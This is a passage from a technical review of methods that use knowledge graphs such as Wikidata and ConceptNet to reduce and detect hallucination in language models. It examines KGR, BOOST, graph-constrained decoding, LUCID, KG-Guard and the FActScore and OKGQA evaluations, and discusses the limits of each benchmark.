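The size of the shift depends heavily on the instruction. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five recent models 450 questions about facts in Wikidata, each preceded by a sentence that stated a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata then told the models that the text might contain errors and to use their own knowledge. The rates for those two models fell to 7.6% and 6.1%, but DeepSeek V3 still followed the text 70.8% of the time.

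Those prompts contained one short sentence. Models make more mistakes when they have to reason over a set of triples. In *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of three systems that retrieve facts from Freebase or Wikidata, including Think-on-Graph. On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a statement that was false or that the retrieved facts didn't support. One question asked for a business conference sponsored by the company PLS Inc. MarketMakers was listed in the triples as a business conference with that sponsor, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo because it sounded like a business event.

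Retrieval also happens before the model writes anything, so it can't be targeted at the false claim the model will make. When someone asked ChatGPT for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, it gave 17 June 1771. Wikidata has 15 April 1771, but that triple is about Nicolas Chopin, whom the question doesn't name. A wider search would find it, along with many irrelevant triples. If the user requests a whole paragraph, it may be impossible to guess which facts the answer will require.

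A system can reduce hallucination by looking up facts for the draft answer or by changing the probabilities of words as the model writes.

### Correcting a draft with KGR

The Chopin example comes from Guan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-Based Retrofitting*. Their method, KGR, checks a draft against Wikidata. A single frozen model does all the language work, guided by solved examples in its prompt:

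1. The model writes a draft that includes its reasoning.
2. It splits the draft into separate factual claims.
3. It picks out the main entities in those claims, and a program fetches the triples around each one.
4. The model reads the triples in batches and selects the relevant ones.
5. It compares each claim with the selected triples and suggests a correction if they disagree.
6. It rewrites the draft using these suggestions, and the process can start again from step 2.

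Repeating the process can matter because a correction may introduce a new error. For example, ChatGPT was asked which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. It first answered that he died in Moscow, the capital of the Central Federal District. Wikidata gave Rome as the place of death, so the model replaced the city but left the rest unchanged, which made Rome the capital of a Russian district. In the second round, the program looked up Rome and found that it is the capital of Lazio, and the model corrected the answer.

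Guan and colleagues included the suggestions in step 5 because they thought the triples alone might not get the model to change its draft. Jeripity Venkata's experiment supports this. When the models had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation, Claude accepted the contradicting sentence 85.1% of the time instead of 99.1%, and DeepSeek V3 accepted it only 53.4% of the time. Claude's rate was 95.3% for the most obscure subjects and 71.7% for the best known. The sentence was always wrong, so the models were right to reject it, but the same tendency could leave errors in a draft. It may be stronger with ConceptNet, because most of its facts are familiar.

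Guan and colleagues tested KGR on three sets of questions, Mintaka, Simple Questions and HotpotQA. Each question in Simple Questions needs one fact, while those in HotpotQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, first for ChatGPT and then for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Method | Simple Questions | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
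|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 22.0 / 34.7 | 42.9 / 36.7 | 18.4 / 22.4 |
| Step-by-step answer | 10.0 / 38.0 | 53.1 / 46.3 | 24.5 / 29.2 |
| Draft checked against web pages | 12.0 / 38.0 | 51.0 / 44.4 | 30.6 / 27.1 |
| Wikidata facts for the question | 54.0 / 56.0 | 48.0 / 44.0 | 28.0 / 22.0 |
| KGR | 58.0 / 54.0 | 53.1 / 52.0 | 32.7 / 34.0 |

Checking the draft made little difference on Simple Questions, where the question already names the relevant entity. It helped more on the other two sets, as expected if the errors arise during reasoning. However, the researchers used only 50 questions from each set, so one question is worth about two points. KGR's largest lead over question-based retrieval, 12 points on HotpotQA, amounts to six questions. On Mintaka, ChatGPT did just as well by reasoning step by step without a graph. With Vicuna, a small open model, KGR did no better than question-based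 retrieval on Mintaka and scored two points lower on HotpotQA.

These scores also cover only the final answer, so they don't show how many false claims remained in the reasoning, which the method is meant to correct.

Most of the failures came from steps 3 and 4. The model often picked out common words such as "films" or "apple" as entities, which brought in many useless triples. This would be harder to avoid with ConceptNet, because nearly all its nodes are common words. Fetching more triples made the model more likely to select the ones it needed, but it also selected many more irrelevant ones.

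### When a claim isn't in the graph

Suppose a system checks this draft against ConceptNet: "People often keep a spare blanket in a closet. A cedar closet keeps moths away." It finds (blanket, AtLocation, closet), which supports the first claim. It finds nothing about cedar and moths, so it can neither confirm nor contradict the second claim.

KGR has no separate rule for this case. Guan and colleagues report that the model can fall back on its own knowledge when the search returns no evidence, so the sentence about moths would probably stay. That sentence is a common belief, but an invented one would stay for the same reason. The checker in *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025), which uses web pages, has only two verdicts, "conflict" and "no conflict detected". It would give both the moth claim and the blanket claim "no conflict detected".

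*RH-RAG* (2026) describes a checker with three verdicts: supported, unsupported and contradicted. It also uses text, not a graph, and calculates

coverage = supported claims / all claims

The blanket draft has a coverage of ½. If that is below a set threshold, the system searches again for evidence on the failed claims and then revises the text. With ConceptNet, a second search would often find nothing either.

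A strict system would then delete the sentence, along with many true ones. *ReGraM* (2026), which uses a medical graph, takes a milder approach. If the graph has no evidence, the system still gives a plausible answer but tells the reader that the evidence is missing.

### Changing word probabilities with BOOST

*BOOST* (Tian, Zhang and Peng, 2023) steers a frozen model while it is writing. The task is concept-to-sentence generation, in which a model must write a plausible sentence that uses all the words it is given, such as "open, hand, oyster, glove". Models of the time often failed at this. For example, given "ant, eat, telephone", GPT-3 wrote that someone had seen an ant eating a telephone.

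BOOST first needs a way to score the common sense of a finished sentence. A small language model extracts triples from the sentence in ConceptNet's format, using four relations: UsedFor, CapableOf, AtLocation and PartOf. The sentence about the ant might give (ant, CapableOf, eat a telephone). The program then passes the head and relation to COMET, a language model trained to complete commonsense triples, which proposes 128 plausible tails. The triple's score is the similarity between its actual tail *t* and the closest proposal:

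score(h, r, t) = maxⱼ cos(e(t), e(tⱼ))

A sentence's score is the average of its triples' scores. Because COMET can generate tails for any head, the scorer avoids the gaps of a fixed graph, but it relies on COMET's predictions, which can be wrong. The sentence scores correlated at only 0.284 with human ratings of common sense, or 0.365 when people had corrected the extracted triples.

A score for finished sentences doesn't indicate which word should come next. The researchers therefore train a small network, or head, to look at an unfinished sentence and estimate the score it will have when complete. Write *x* for the input words, *y* for the text so far, *w* for a possible next word and R for the estimate. If *p* is the frozen model's probability for that word, the new probability is

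q(w | x, y) = p(w | x, y) × R(x, y, w) / R(x, y)

A word becomes more likely if it raises the expected score and less likely if it lowers it.

Suppose the text so far is "The ant ate the" and only two words can follow. These numbers are invented.

| Next word | Model's probability | Expected score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| crumb | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

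The products add up to 0.50, the expected score before the next word is chosen. Dividing each product by 0.50 gives the last column. "Crumb" is now more likely than "phone", but the model would still write "phone" more than a third of the time.

The effect on a whole sentence is also moderate. Multiplying the formula over all the words cancels the intermediate estimates. If the estimates are exact, the sentence's new probability is its old one times its score, divided by the average score for that input. A sentence that scores 0.8 therefore gains only a factor of two over one that scores 0.4. If the frozen model gives a silly sentence a much higher probability than sensible ones, BOOST may not stop the model from producing it.

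The head is trained on sentences generated by the frozen model, about 1.5 million for GPT-2 and 300,000 for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. The head is one-twelfth to one-eighth the size of the model it steers, so it adds little to generation time.

### Results on the two benchmarks

The researchers used two test sets. CommonGen has 993 lists of everyday words. The other has 993 ConceptNet triples from CSK-PN describing things that are not normally the case, such as wearing sunglasses at night. Human raters scored the common sense of each sentence from 1 to 4. The table gives the average score without and with BOOST.

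| Model | CommonGen | CSK-PN |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, instruction only | 2.86 → 3.14 | 2.78 → 3.07 |
| Alpaca, instruction only | 2.98 → 3.36 | 3.26 → 3.51 |
| Alpaca, with solved examples | 3.19 → 3.38 | 3.27 → 3.40 |
| Alpaca, after brief training | 3.02 → 3.36 | 3.07 → 3.21 |
| GPT-2, after brief training | 2.31 → 2.64 | 3.10 → 3.33 |

The ratings rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.38 points. Different rows came from separate rounds of rating, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The first three models improved about as much as the last two, although only the last two had some training on the task before the researchers froze them.

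Leaving out an awkward word can also make a sentence fit common sense better. With GPT-2 on CommonGen, BOOST's sentences included 90.9% of the required words. Adding a reward for using every word raised this to 96.1% but lowered the common-sense rating from 2.64 to 2.54.

In a separate comparison, Alpaca with BOOST and solved examples scored 3.44 on CommonGen, almost the same as ChatGPT's 3.46. ChatGPT did better on CSK-PN, scoring 3.49 against 3.38. Raters also compared 100 pairs of CSK-PN sentences. They judged ChatGPT's sentence more sensible in 53 pairs and BOOST's in 30, but overall they preferred BOOST's in 47 pairs and ChatGPT's in 28, partly because they found ChatGPT's sentences dull. Both systems are now old, and a current model would probably make fewer such mistakes without help.

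These ratings measure plausibility, not truth. "A black ant eating on the side of a brown telephone" is sensible, but it doesn't describe an actual ant, so it can't be judged true or false. BOOST is therefore better evidence that a commonsense scorer can reduce absurd statements than that it can reduce factual errors.

*GRAD* (2025) applies a similar idea to factual text. It builds a graph of which tokens follow one another in a set of retrieved documents, rather than a graph of facts about the world, and uses it to adjust the model's probabilities without training. The paper reports reducing hallucination by up to 8.6%.

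### Ruling words out completely

A program can also forbid words outright. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes constrained decoding, in which software checks which tokens would satisfy a rule and sets the probability of all others to zero. If the rule excluded "phone" in the example above, "crumb" would have a probability of 1.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) restricts a model to writing paths that exist in a graph. A program lists the paths within two hops of the entities in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, a structure that shows which tokens can come next. A small model writes ten of these paths, each with a tentative answer, and a larger frozen model reads them and gives the final answer. *Decoding on Graphs* (2024) describes a variant that applies the restriction only while the model writes a triple and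 lets it write freely in between.

With the restriction, every path behind a correct answer was in the graph on two sets of Freebase questions. Without it, only 48.1% of the paths behind correct answers on ComplexWebQuestions were in the graph, although the model answered about as many questions correctly. In one case, an unrestricted model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he is from Mobile, Alabama.

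However, the guarantee covers only the path's existence in the graph. The path can still be irrelevant or contain a false triple, and the larger model can ignore it. Choosing useful paths also took training. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the paths, the responses to 92.74% of WebQuestionsSP questions included a correct answer, compared with 28.25% when the same model had no such training.

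Luo and colleagues then switched the graph to ConceptNet without retraining the path model. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 79% to 85% with ChatGPT and from 91% to 94% with GPT-4o-mini. The gains are encouraging, though ConceptNet has an advantage here because the questions came from it.

### Detecting errors with LUCID and KG-Guard

Detectors leave the answer as it is and estimate whether it is wrong. Zhu and colleagues built one called LUCID, which combines three kinds of information:

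- the attention scores inside the language model, which indicate how much each retrieved node and relation influenced the tokens of the answer
- the similarity between each relation and the question
- the way the retrieved triples connect

A graph neural network turns these into a probability that the response contains a hallucination. The researchers trained it on responses from one system and tested it on three systems and three sets of questions. Its accuracy ranged from 66% to 79%, but a detector that approved every response would be right about 70% of the time on average, because only about 30% of the responses contained hallucinations.

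A fairer measure is AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad response a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5, and LUCID scored between 0.72 and 0.81. In every setting, it had the best average result of the 16 methods tested, though often by a small margin.

Even an imperfect detector can save money. Zhu and colleagues let a free 7-billion-parameter model answer first, then sent the answers that LUCID flagged to a much larger paid one. With Think-on-Graph on WebQuestionsSP, this raised accuracy from 67.25% to 73.20% and cost $26.77. The larger model alone reached 74.27% and cost $64.25.

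KG-Guard, from Sawczyn and colleagues, checks a language model's answers without looking inside the model. It takes the question, the retrieved graph and the nodes that the model gave as its answer, and marks which nodes the question mentions and which the model chose. A graph network then classifies each chosen node as right or wrong. A wrong node is often connected differently to the things in the question than a right one would be.

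The table compares KG-Guard with a rule that marks every answer wrong. F1 here combines the share of flagged nodes that are wrong with the share of wrong nodes that the detector flags. PUGG is a set of Polish questions based on Wikidata, and the other two sets use Freebase.

| Measure | WebQuestionsSP | ComplexWebQuestions | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard, F1 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| "Always wrong", F1 | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
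| KG-Guard, accuracy % | 85.9 | 83.5 | 78.8 |
| "Always wrong", accuracy % | 49.1 | 71.7 | 71.6 |

More than 70% of the answers in the last two sets were wrong, so the rule scores well on F1 there. KG-Guard's advantage is clearer in accuracy. A version given only the question reached an F1 of 70.8 on WebQuestionsSP and 81.7 on PUGG. On PUGG, most of the score seems to come from recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong.

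Asking another language model to judge the answers was less reliable than KG-Guard. On WebQuestionsSP, GPT-5-mini was right about 85.3% of the nodes it flagged, but it missed more than half of the wrong nodes. When G-Retriever produced the answers, however, GPT-5-mini beat KG-Guard on all three datasets, with an F1 of 85.9 against 77.4 on WebQuestionsSP.

Sawczyn and colleagues also told the answering model which nodes KG-Guard had flagged and let it retry up to five times. The share of questions with exactly the right set of answers rose from 42.8% to 60.4% on WebQuestionsSP, and by about 17 points on each of the other two datasets. Most of the gain came from the first retry. The model searched the same piece of the graph each time, so it couldn't find an answer that retrieval had missed.

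The two detectors' accuracy figures aren't directly comparable because LUCID looks for any false or unsupported statement in a response, while KG-Guard only checks whether each answer node is on the list of correct answers. Neither study used ConceptNet, where it would be harder to draw up such a list.

### Cost, access and guarantees

| Method | Work beyond a prompt with facts | Access to the answering model | Guarantee |
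|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the prompt | None | Text only | None |
| KGR | Extra model calls in every round | Text only | None |
| BOOST | Training a head on the model's own sentences | Probabilities of all next tokens | None |
| Graph-constrained Reasoning | A fine-tuned path model and a second call | Text only, but full control of the path model | Every path is in the graph |
| LUCID | Training on labelled responses | Attention scores | None |
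| KG-Guard | Training on labelled answers | Text only | None |

Luo and colleagues timed several methods on WebQuestionsSP. Ordinary similarity-based retrieval took 0.87 to 1.77 seconds per question, Graph-constrained Reasoning took 3.60 seconds, and Think-on-Graph took 16.14 seconds. KG-Guard adds very little running time because it needs no further calls to a language model, but its developers trained a separate version for each combination of answering model and retrieval method.

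BOOST needs token probabilities, so it couldn't be used with ChatGPT, whose interface didn't supply them. But its scorer needs only finished text, so someone using a closed model could generate several sentences, score each one and keep the highest-scoring one. Tian, Zhang and Peng didn't test this, and the scorer's weak agreement with human raters would limit the benefit.

A check like KGR's is the easiest of these methods to add to a text-only model using ConceptNet because it needs no training. It would work best on short drafts with simple claims that ConceptNet's relations can express, such as what things are for or where people keep them.

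## How much hallucination the method removes

Most results so far are accuracy scores, which measure the share of questions where a model named the right entity or picked the right option. They show whether retrieved facts help a model answer correctly, but not how many false statements it makes.

### Accuracy and hallucination

One CommonsenseQA question is "Where would I not want a fox?" The expected answer is "hen house", and the other options include "England" and "mountains". A model that picks "hen house" gets the point even if it guessed or its explanation is full of errors, while picking "England" loses the point even though the model hasn't said anything clearly false. The response about JaMarcus Russell in Luo and colleagues' example would also get full marks, because its answer is correct despite the false birthplace.

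Multiple-choice tests also give no credit for declining to answer, whereas random guessing among five options scores about 20%. According to *Concept Tokens* (2026), Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that hallucinations persist partly because training and evaluation reward plausible guesses.

Sui, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* that a short answer may be wrong because the system retrieved the wrong facts or because the model made the answer up. An accuracy score can't distinguish between these causes.

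Some researchers nevertheless treat errors and hallucinations as the same thing. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) counts every wrong answer on two multiple-choice tests as a hallucination and uses "hallucinated" and "incorrect" interchangeably. The paper states this and follows earlier work, but a reader who saw only the headline figure could mistake a test score for a count of invented facts.

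Studies of knowledge graphs often rely on accuracy too. Wagner and colleagues searched three databases in December 2024, checked 103 publications and analysed nine, all of which aimed to reduce hallucination. In the review's table of results, eight report accuracy or exact matches, and the other reports how well a system made predictions from patients' records. None reports the number of false statements in free text. The reviewers concluded from the higher scores that graphs make hallucination less likely. That inference is fair for short factual answers, where a wrong answer is usually also a false statement, but weak for paragraphs.

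The gains in the review are relative and vary widely. On two-hop questions from MetaQA, a set of questions about films, one system raised accuracy by 320%, to 99.1%. The only study that used CommonsenseQA reported a gain of 4%, or about two percentage points, to an accuracy of 59%.

### FActScore and SAFE

To measure hallucination in longer text, researchers split it into single claims and check each one. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) did this with biographies written by language models, using Wikipedia as the reference. It defined a claim, or "atomic fact", as a short sentence with one piece of information. Whole sentences are too large a unit because they often mix supported and unsupported claims. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of sentences did, and the average sentence contained 4.4 claims.

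For an answer *y*, the score is

f(y) = claims in *y* that the reference supports / all claims in *y*

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Biographies and Wikipedia fit these assumptions fairly well.

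Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and uses a language model to judge each claim. They report an error rate below 2%.

SAFE, a later measure, also splits the text into claims, but it uses a language model to check each one through a series of Google searches, so it can accept a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

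Suppose a model writes a short biography of the physicist Marie Curie that contains these ten claims:

| | Claim about Marie Curie | Does Wikipedia support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was born in Warsaw | Yes |
| 2 | Was born in 1867 | Yes |
| 3 | Was the youngest of four children | No, there were five |
| 4 | Studied in Paris | Yes |
| 5 | Married Pierre Curie | Yes |
| 6 | Discovered polonium with Pierre Curie | Yes |
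| 7 | Shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes |
| 8 | Won the 1912 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | No, it was the 1911 prize |
| 9 | Had three daughters | No, two |
| 10 | Disliked coffee | No, assuming Wikipedia doesn't mention it |

Wikipedia supports six of the ten claims, so the score is 60%. The claim about coffee counts against the model, although it may be true. The table below shows three ways to raise the score to 80%.

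| Version of the answer | Supported | Unsupported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Corrects claims 8 and 9 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Stops after claim 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Adds ten more supported claims | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Only the first of these changes corrects any errors. Stopping early removes three of the four unsupported claims but also loses two supported ones, and adding claims leaves every error in place. Readers need both the number of claims and the percentage to tell these cases apart.

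A system that grounds a model in a graph could easily raise its score by adding claims. *From Hallucinations to Facts* (Joshi, Sengupta and Ekbal, 2024) takes triples about the environment from Wikipedia. Its formula for the final response adds sentences written from these triples to the model's first answer. Applied literally, the formula would dilute the errors in the first answer without removing them.

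Min and colleagues warn that a model can also score higher by writing fewer facts or by declining to answer. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the time and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, almost never declined and scored 42.5%. Counting refusals as zero would have lowered the scores to 50.0% and 42.3%, cutting the gap by about half.

PerplexityAI, which searched the web before writing, had a FActScore of 71.5%, although it could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. In a sample of 30 of its unsupported claims, 13 contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia, and another seven described things that the relevant page would probably have mentioned if they were true. Five were subjective, and human checkers had mislabeled three. A low FActScore is therefore a sign of hallucination, but it doesn't show what share of the claims are false.

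### The OKGQA experiment

Sui and colleagues used both measures to test whether facts from a graph make paragraph-length answers more reliable. Their test, OKGQA, has 850 questions about people, events and organisations in DBpedia. A language model wrote the questions from templates, and human raters helped refine the model's instructions. Some questions ask for a description or an explanation, such as how Alexander the Great and Aristotle were connected and why that mattered. Others ask for comparisons, predictions or judgements.

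For each question, a program collected everything within two hops of the entities named, then used personalized PageRank to discard distant nodes. On average, this reduced the graph from 7,171 nodes and 8,213 links to 48 nodes and 152 links, and its text from 348,715 tokens to 2,452. The program then gave prizes to the nodes and links most similar to the question, as G-Retriever does, and selected facts in one of three forms:

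- separate triples with the highest prizes
- paths that start at high-prize nodes and extend link by link
- a connected subgraph, chosen with the prize-collecting Steiner tree

The prompt introduced these as facts that "might be relevant", much like the cautious wording that helped GPT-3 when KAPING failed to retrieve the right facts. The researchers compared this with no added facts, with step-by-step reasoning and with IRCoT, which alternates between reasoning and retrieving passages from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini did the checking for both measures. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

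| Help given to GPT-4o | FActScore, % | SAFE, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 82.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 54.3 | 80.1 |
| Wikipedia passages (IRCoT) | 69.5 | 87.4 |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Subgraphs | 75.3 | 90.8 |

Adding paths cut the share of unsupported claims by about 45% on both tests. It fell from 44.7% to 24.4% by FActScore and from 17.5% to 9.8% by SAFE, the more generous test.

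Reasoning alone didn't improve the model's FActScore, which fell slightly further, to 53.2%, when the model also sampled several lines of reasoning and looked for agreement between them. But a language model rated the relevance of these answers at 75.8%, up from 68.1% without reasoning. Since the rating rose when factual accuracy didn't, a general quality rating is a poor substitute for checking claims.

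The other four models improved as well.

| Model | FActScore, no facts | Triples | Paths | Subgraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 72.5 | 75.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.2 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 45.1 | 62.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 44.4 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 63.1 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 40.9 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

Connected facts did better than separate triples for every model, though only by about three points in most cases. Separate triples may do worse because ranking them individually can miss connecting facts.

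Paths raised the score by 20.3 points for four of the five models and by 18.9 for Mistral. Those four gains differ by at most 0.03 points, although the reported margins of error are as high as 1.3 points. In KAPING's tests, by contrast, the smallest models often gained far more than the largest. The gains might well be similar if all the models mostly repeated the facts in the prompt, but such a close match is hard to explain. Another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

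### Overlap between DBpedia and the checkers

The design of OKGQA favours the graph because the researchers generated the questions from DBpedia's own entities and relations. They state that DBpedia can answer all of the questions, and they found complete relation paths between the relevant entities for 87% of them. Questions that people write without looking at a graph are much harder to answer from one. On Mintaka, only 62% had an answer within two hops in Wikidata.

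Second, DBpedia comes from Wikipedia, and FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia, so it will almost certainly count a claim copied from a DBpedia triple as correct. If Wikipedia is wrong, the triple may contain the same error and still pass. The score therefore partly measures how much of FActScore's reference material was in the prompt. The gain is still meaningful, because Wikipedia is mostly reliable and the models could have ignored the facts they were given.

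The SAFE results suggest that this overlap doesn't explain the whole gain, since SAFE can use any page that Google finds and shows a similar relative reduction. But Google often returns Wikipedia pages, so SAFE isn't fully independent of Wikipedia either. A stronger test would use only sources that don't derive from Wikipedia.

The overlap can't easily explain why the graph beat Wikipedia passages, because the graph was also drawn from Wikipedia. But the comparison isn't quite even, because IRCoT includes step-by-step reasoning, which slightly lowered GPT-4o's scores in the other tests. Triples combined with reasoning and repeated sampling had a FActScore of 71.5%, only two points above IRCoT. Paths with the same additions scored 74.5%, so selecting connected facts may still help.

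The choice of questions is another weakness. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific, objective claims. In OKGQA, 364 of the 850 questions (43%) ask for predictions, evaluations or practical applications. One asks how climate change policies will develop. No graph of present facts contains the answer, and a checker can verify only the background in the reply. Some of the clearest reported improvements were nevertheless on questions that ask for predictions or evaluations, probably because the models filled these answers with checkable background from the graph.

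Sui and colleagues don't give the number of claims per answer, so the results can't show whether the models made fewer errors, added more true statements or wrote less. Shorter answers are probably not the main cause, because the rating for comprehensiveness rose from 65.4% to 76.6% when GPT-4o received subgraphs. But GPT-4o-mini gave those ratings, and they don't measure how many claims an answer contains.

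The choice of checker seems to matter less. The researchers repeated the evaluation on 100 questions with Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as checkers. Agreement between pairs of checkers was 0.74 to 0.78 for FActScore and 0.70 to 0.74 for SAFE, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also had people rate the quality of the answers, but not whether individual claims were true.

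OKGQA is still much better evidence about hallucination than a multiple-choice score, because it checks what the models wrote. It shows that relevant facts from a graph can greatly reduce unsupported claims when the graph covers the question, but not how often a graph will cover the questions people ask. DBpedia's facts about Nixon or Tesla are also very different from ConceptNet's facts about towels.

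### How CommonsenseQA came from ConceptNet

Much of the evidence for ConceptNet comes from CommonsenseQA, including KnowGPT's main result. Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), in *CommonsenseQA*, explain how they made the test:

1. They removed ConceptNet triples with general relations, such as RelatedTo, or relations that other researchers had already studied heavily, such as IsA. They also removed those with non-English concepts, phrases of more than four words and pairs of nearly identical terms. This left 236,208 triples with 22 relations.
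2. They grouped triples that shared a head and a relation. For example, ConceptNet places a waterfall, a bridge and a valley at a river.
3. A crowdworker saw the word "river" and the three places, and wrote a question for each place that the other two wouldn't answer. Each question had to mention the river.
4. The worker added two more wrong options, one from ConceptNet with the same relation and one invented.
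5. Two other workers tried to answer each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one succeeded.

This produced 12,247 questions, and 47.3% of them came from AtLocation.

The procedure helps systems that use ConceptNet. Each question contains a word or phrase that is a node in the graph, so matching concepts is easy, and that node links directly to the right answer. The link always has a fairly specific label because the researchers removed RelatedTo. In ordinary use, none of these conditions is guaranteed, especially with new or rare objects.

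The advantage is limited because at least three of the four wrong options have the same link to the same node. A program that used only ConceptNet's AtLocation links to "river" could rule out at most one of the five options, which would raise its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%. Larger gains have to come from something else, such as links between the right answer and other words in the question.

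The workers also never saw the relation's name, so their questions often have little to do with it. One question, about what audiences clap for, came from an AtLocation triple but concerns social conventions. Putting the original triple in the prompt may not help a model answer such a question.

CommonsenseQA therefore makes it easy for ConceptNet to supply something relevant, but using that material is still hard for a model. The benchmark doesn't test hallucination. The study in Wagner and colleagues' review gained only about two points on it, even though its search started from a "question concept" supplied with each question, probably the node that the crowdworker had been given.

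### Free text written with ConceptNet

There is little direct evidence of how grounding in ConceptNet affects hallucination. None of the ConceptNet experiments described so far, including those with A-CAP and BOOST, split a model's free text into claims and counted the false ones. Other work on dialogue and stories may include such counts, but studies in these fields usually focus on measuring quality or common sense.

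The evaluation in one dialogue study comes close to measuring how much hallucination the method removes, but doesn't measure it directly. In *ConceptNet infused DialoGPT for Underlying Commonsense Understanding and Reasoning*, Liu, Maier and colleagues (2022) aimed to build a chatbot that writes both a reply and the everyday knowledge behind the conversation. They froze the weights of DialoGPT, a model trained on conversations, and trained small added layers on 359,421 random walks through ConceptNet, such as one from "autobraking" to "automatic", "auto", "automobile" and "car". Later stages trained the whole model, so DialoGPT's weights didn't stay frozen.

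After the first stage, the model could write new triples. Two annotators judged whether 100 triples that aren't in ConceptNet made sense. One accepted 87 and the other accepted 88, and the reported agreement of about 94% means that both accepted the same 82. This suggests most of the new triples were plausible, but a plausible triple can be false, and the annotators didn't rate statements in the chatbot's replies. A strict test of faithfulness to ConceptNet would count all 100 triples as hallucinations.

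Measuring hallucination with FActScore would be difficult here because ConceptNet doesn't meet FActScore's assumptions. People can reasonably disagree about whether "spiders spin webs" supports a claim about a spider that doesn't spin webs. The graph also contains overlapping facts, and it omits so much that a checker relying on it would reject many true claims.

A better experiment would use ConceptNet only to supply facts and would check the answers another way, such as with human raters or a web search. The same frozen model would write about everyday subjects with and without the facts. The researchers would report how many true, false and unverifiable claims it made in each case, and how long the answers were. A third condition would use random triples, since even these raised average accuracy in KAPING's tests.

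### What current models gain from everyday facts

How much a knowledge graph can help also depends on how often the model lacks an everyday fact. *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 700 CommonsenseQA questions. The study built its own graph instead of using ConceptNet and tried six ways of retrieving facts from it with Llama 2, a 2023 model.

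| Model | Facts from a graph | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | None | 39.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Weakest of the six methods | 42.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Best of the six methods | 51.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | None | 68.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 73.8 |
| GPT-4o | None | 84.6 |

The best graph method added 12.4 points, but switching to a newer model of about the same size added 34.7. In KAPING, by contrast, a small model with facts from Freebase beat a much larger one without them. The results probably differ because training data cover everyday facts much better than obscure ones.

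Yuan and colleagues didn't test the graph methods on the stronger models, so their results don't show how much those models would gain. The closest evidence is the three-point gain that Luo and colleagues reported for GPT-4o-mini with ConceptNet. GPT-4o-mini's baseline of 91% in that study is higher than GPT-4o's score in the table, probably because the two studies used different prompts and selections of questions. Small differences between the studies therefore mean little.

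This test also leaves little room for improvement. Human accuracy was 88.9% when Talmor and colleagues released it, and some questions have debatable answers because only one of the two checkers had to agree with the answer key. A strong model with all the relevant knowledge may still miss one of these questions by choosing another reasonable option.

Newer models rarely miss easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find simple. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These prompts were harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because each set of four was developed from a question that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four attempts.

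The same five models were less dependable when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, averaging 85.8%. But given several chances, they succeeded at least once on every set of related questions. A model that sometimes gives the right answer usually has the knowledge it needs, so missing facts probably don't cause most of these failures. A reminder in the prompt might still make its answers more consistent, which would be worth testing.

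ConceptNet couldn't fix most of the remaining errors. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the benchmark. In one prompt, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. A triple about coffee and mugs doesn't help answer that question. However, only 16 of the 544 prompts are in the common sense and basic physics category, so the benchmark gives little information about everyday knowledge.

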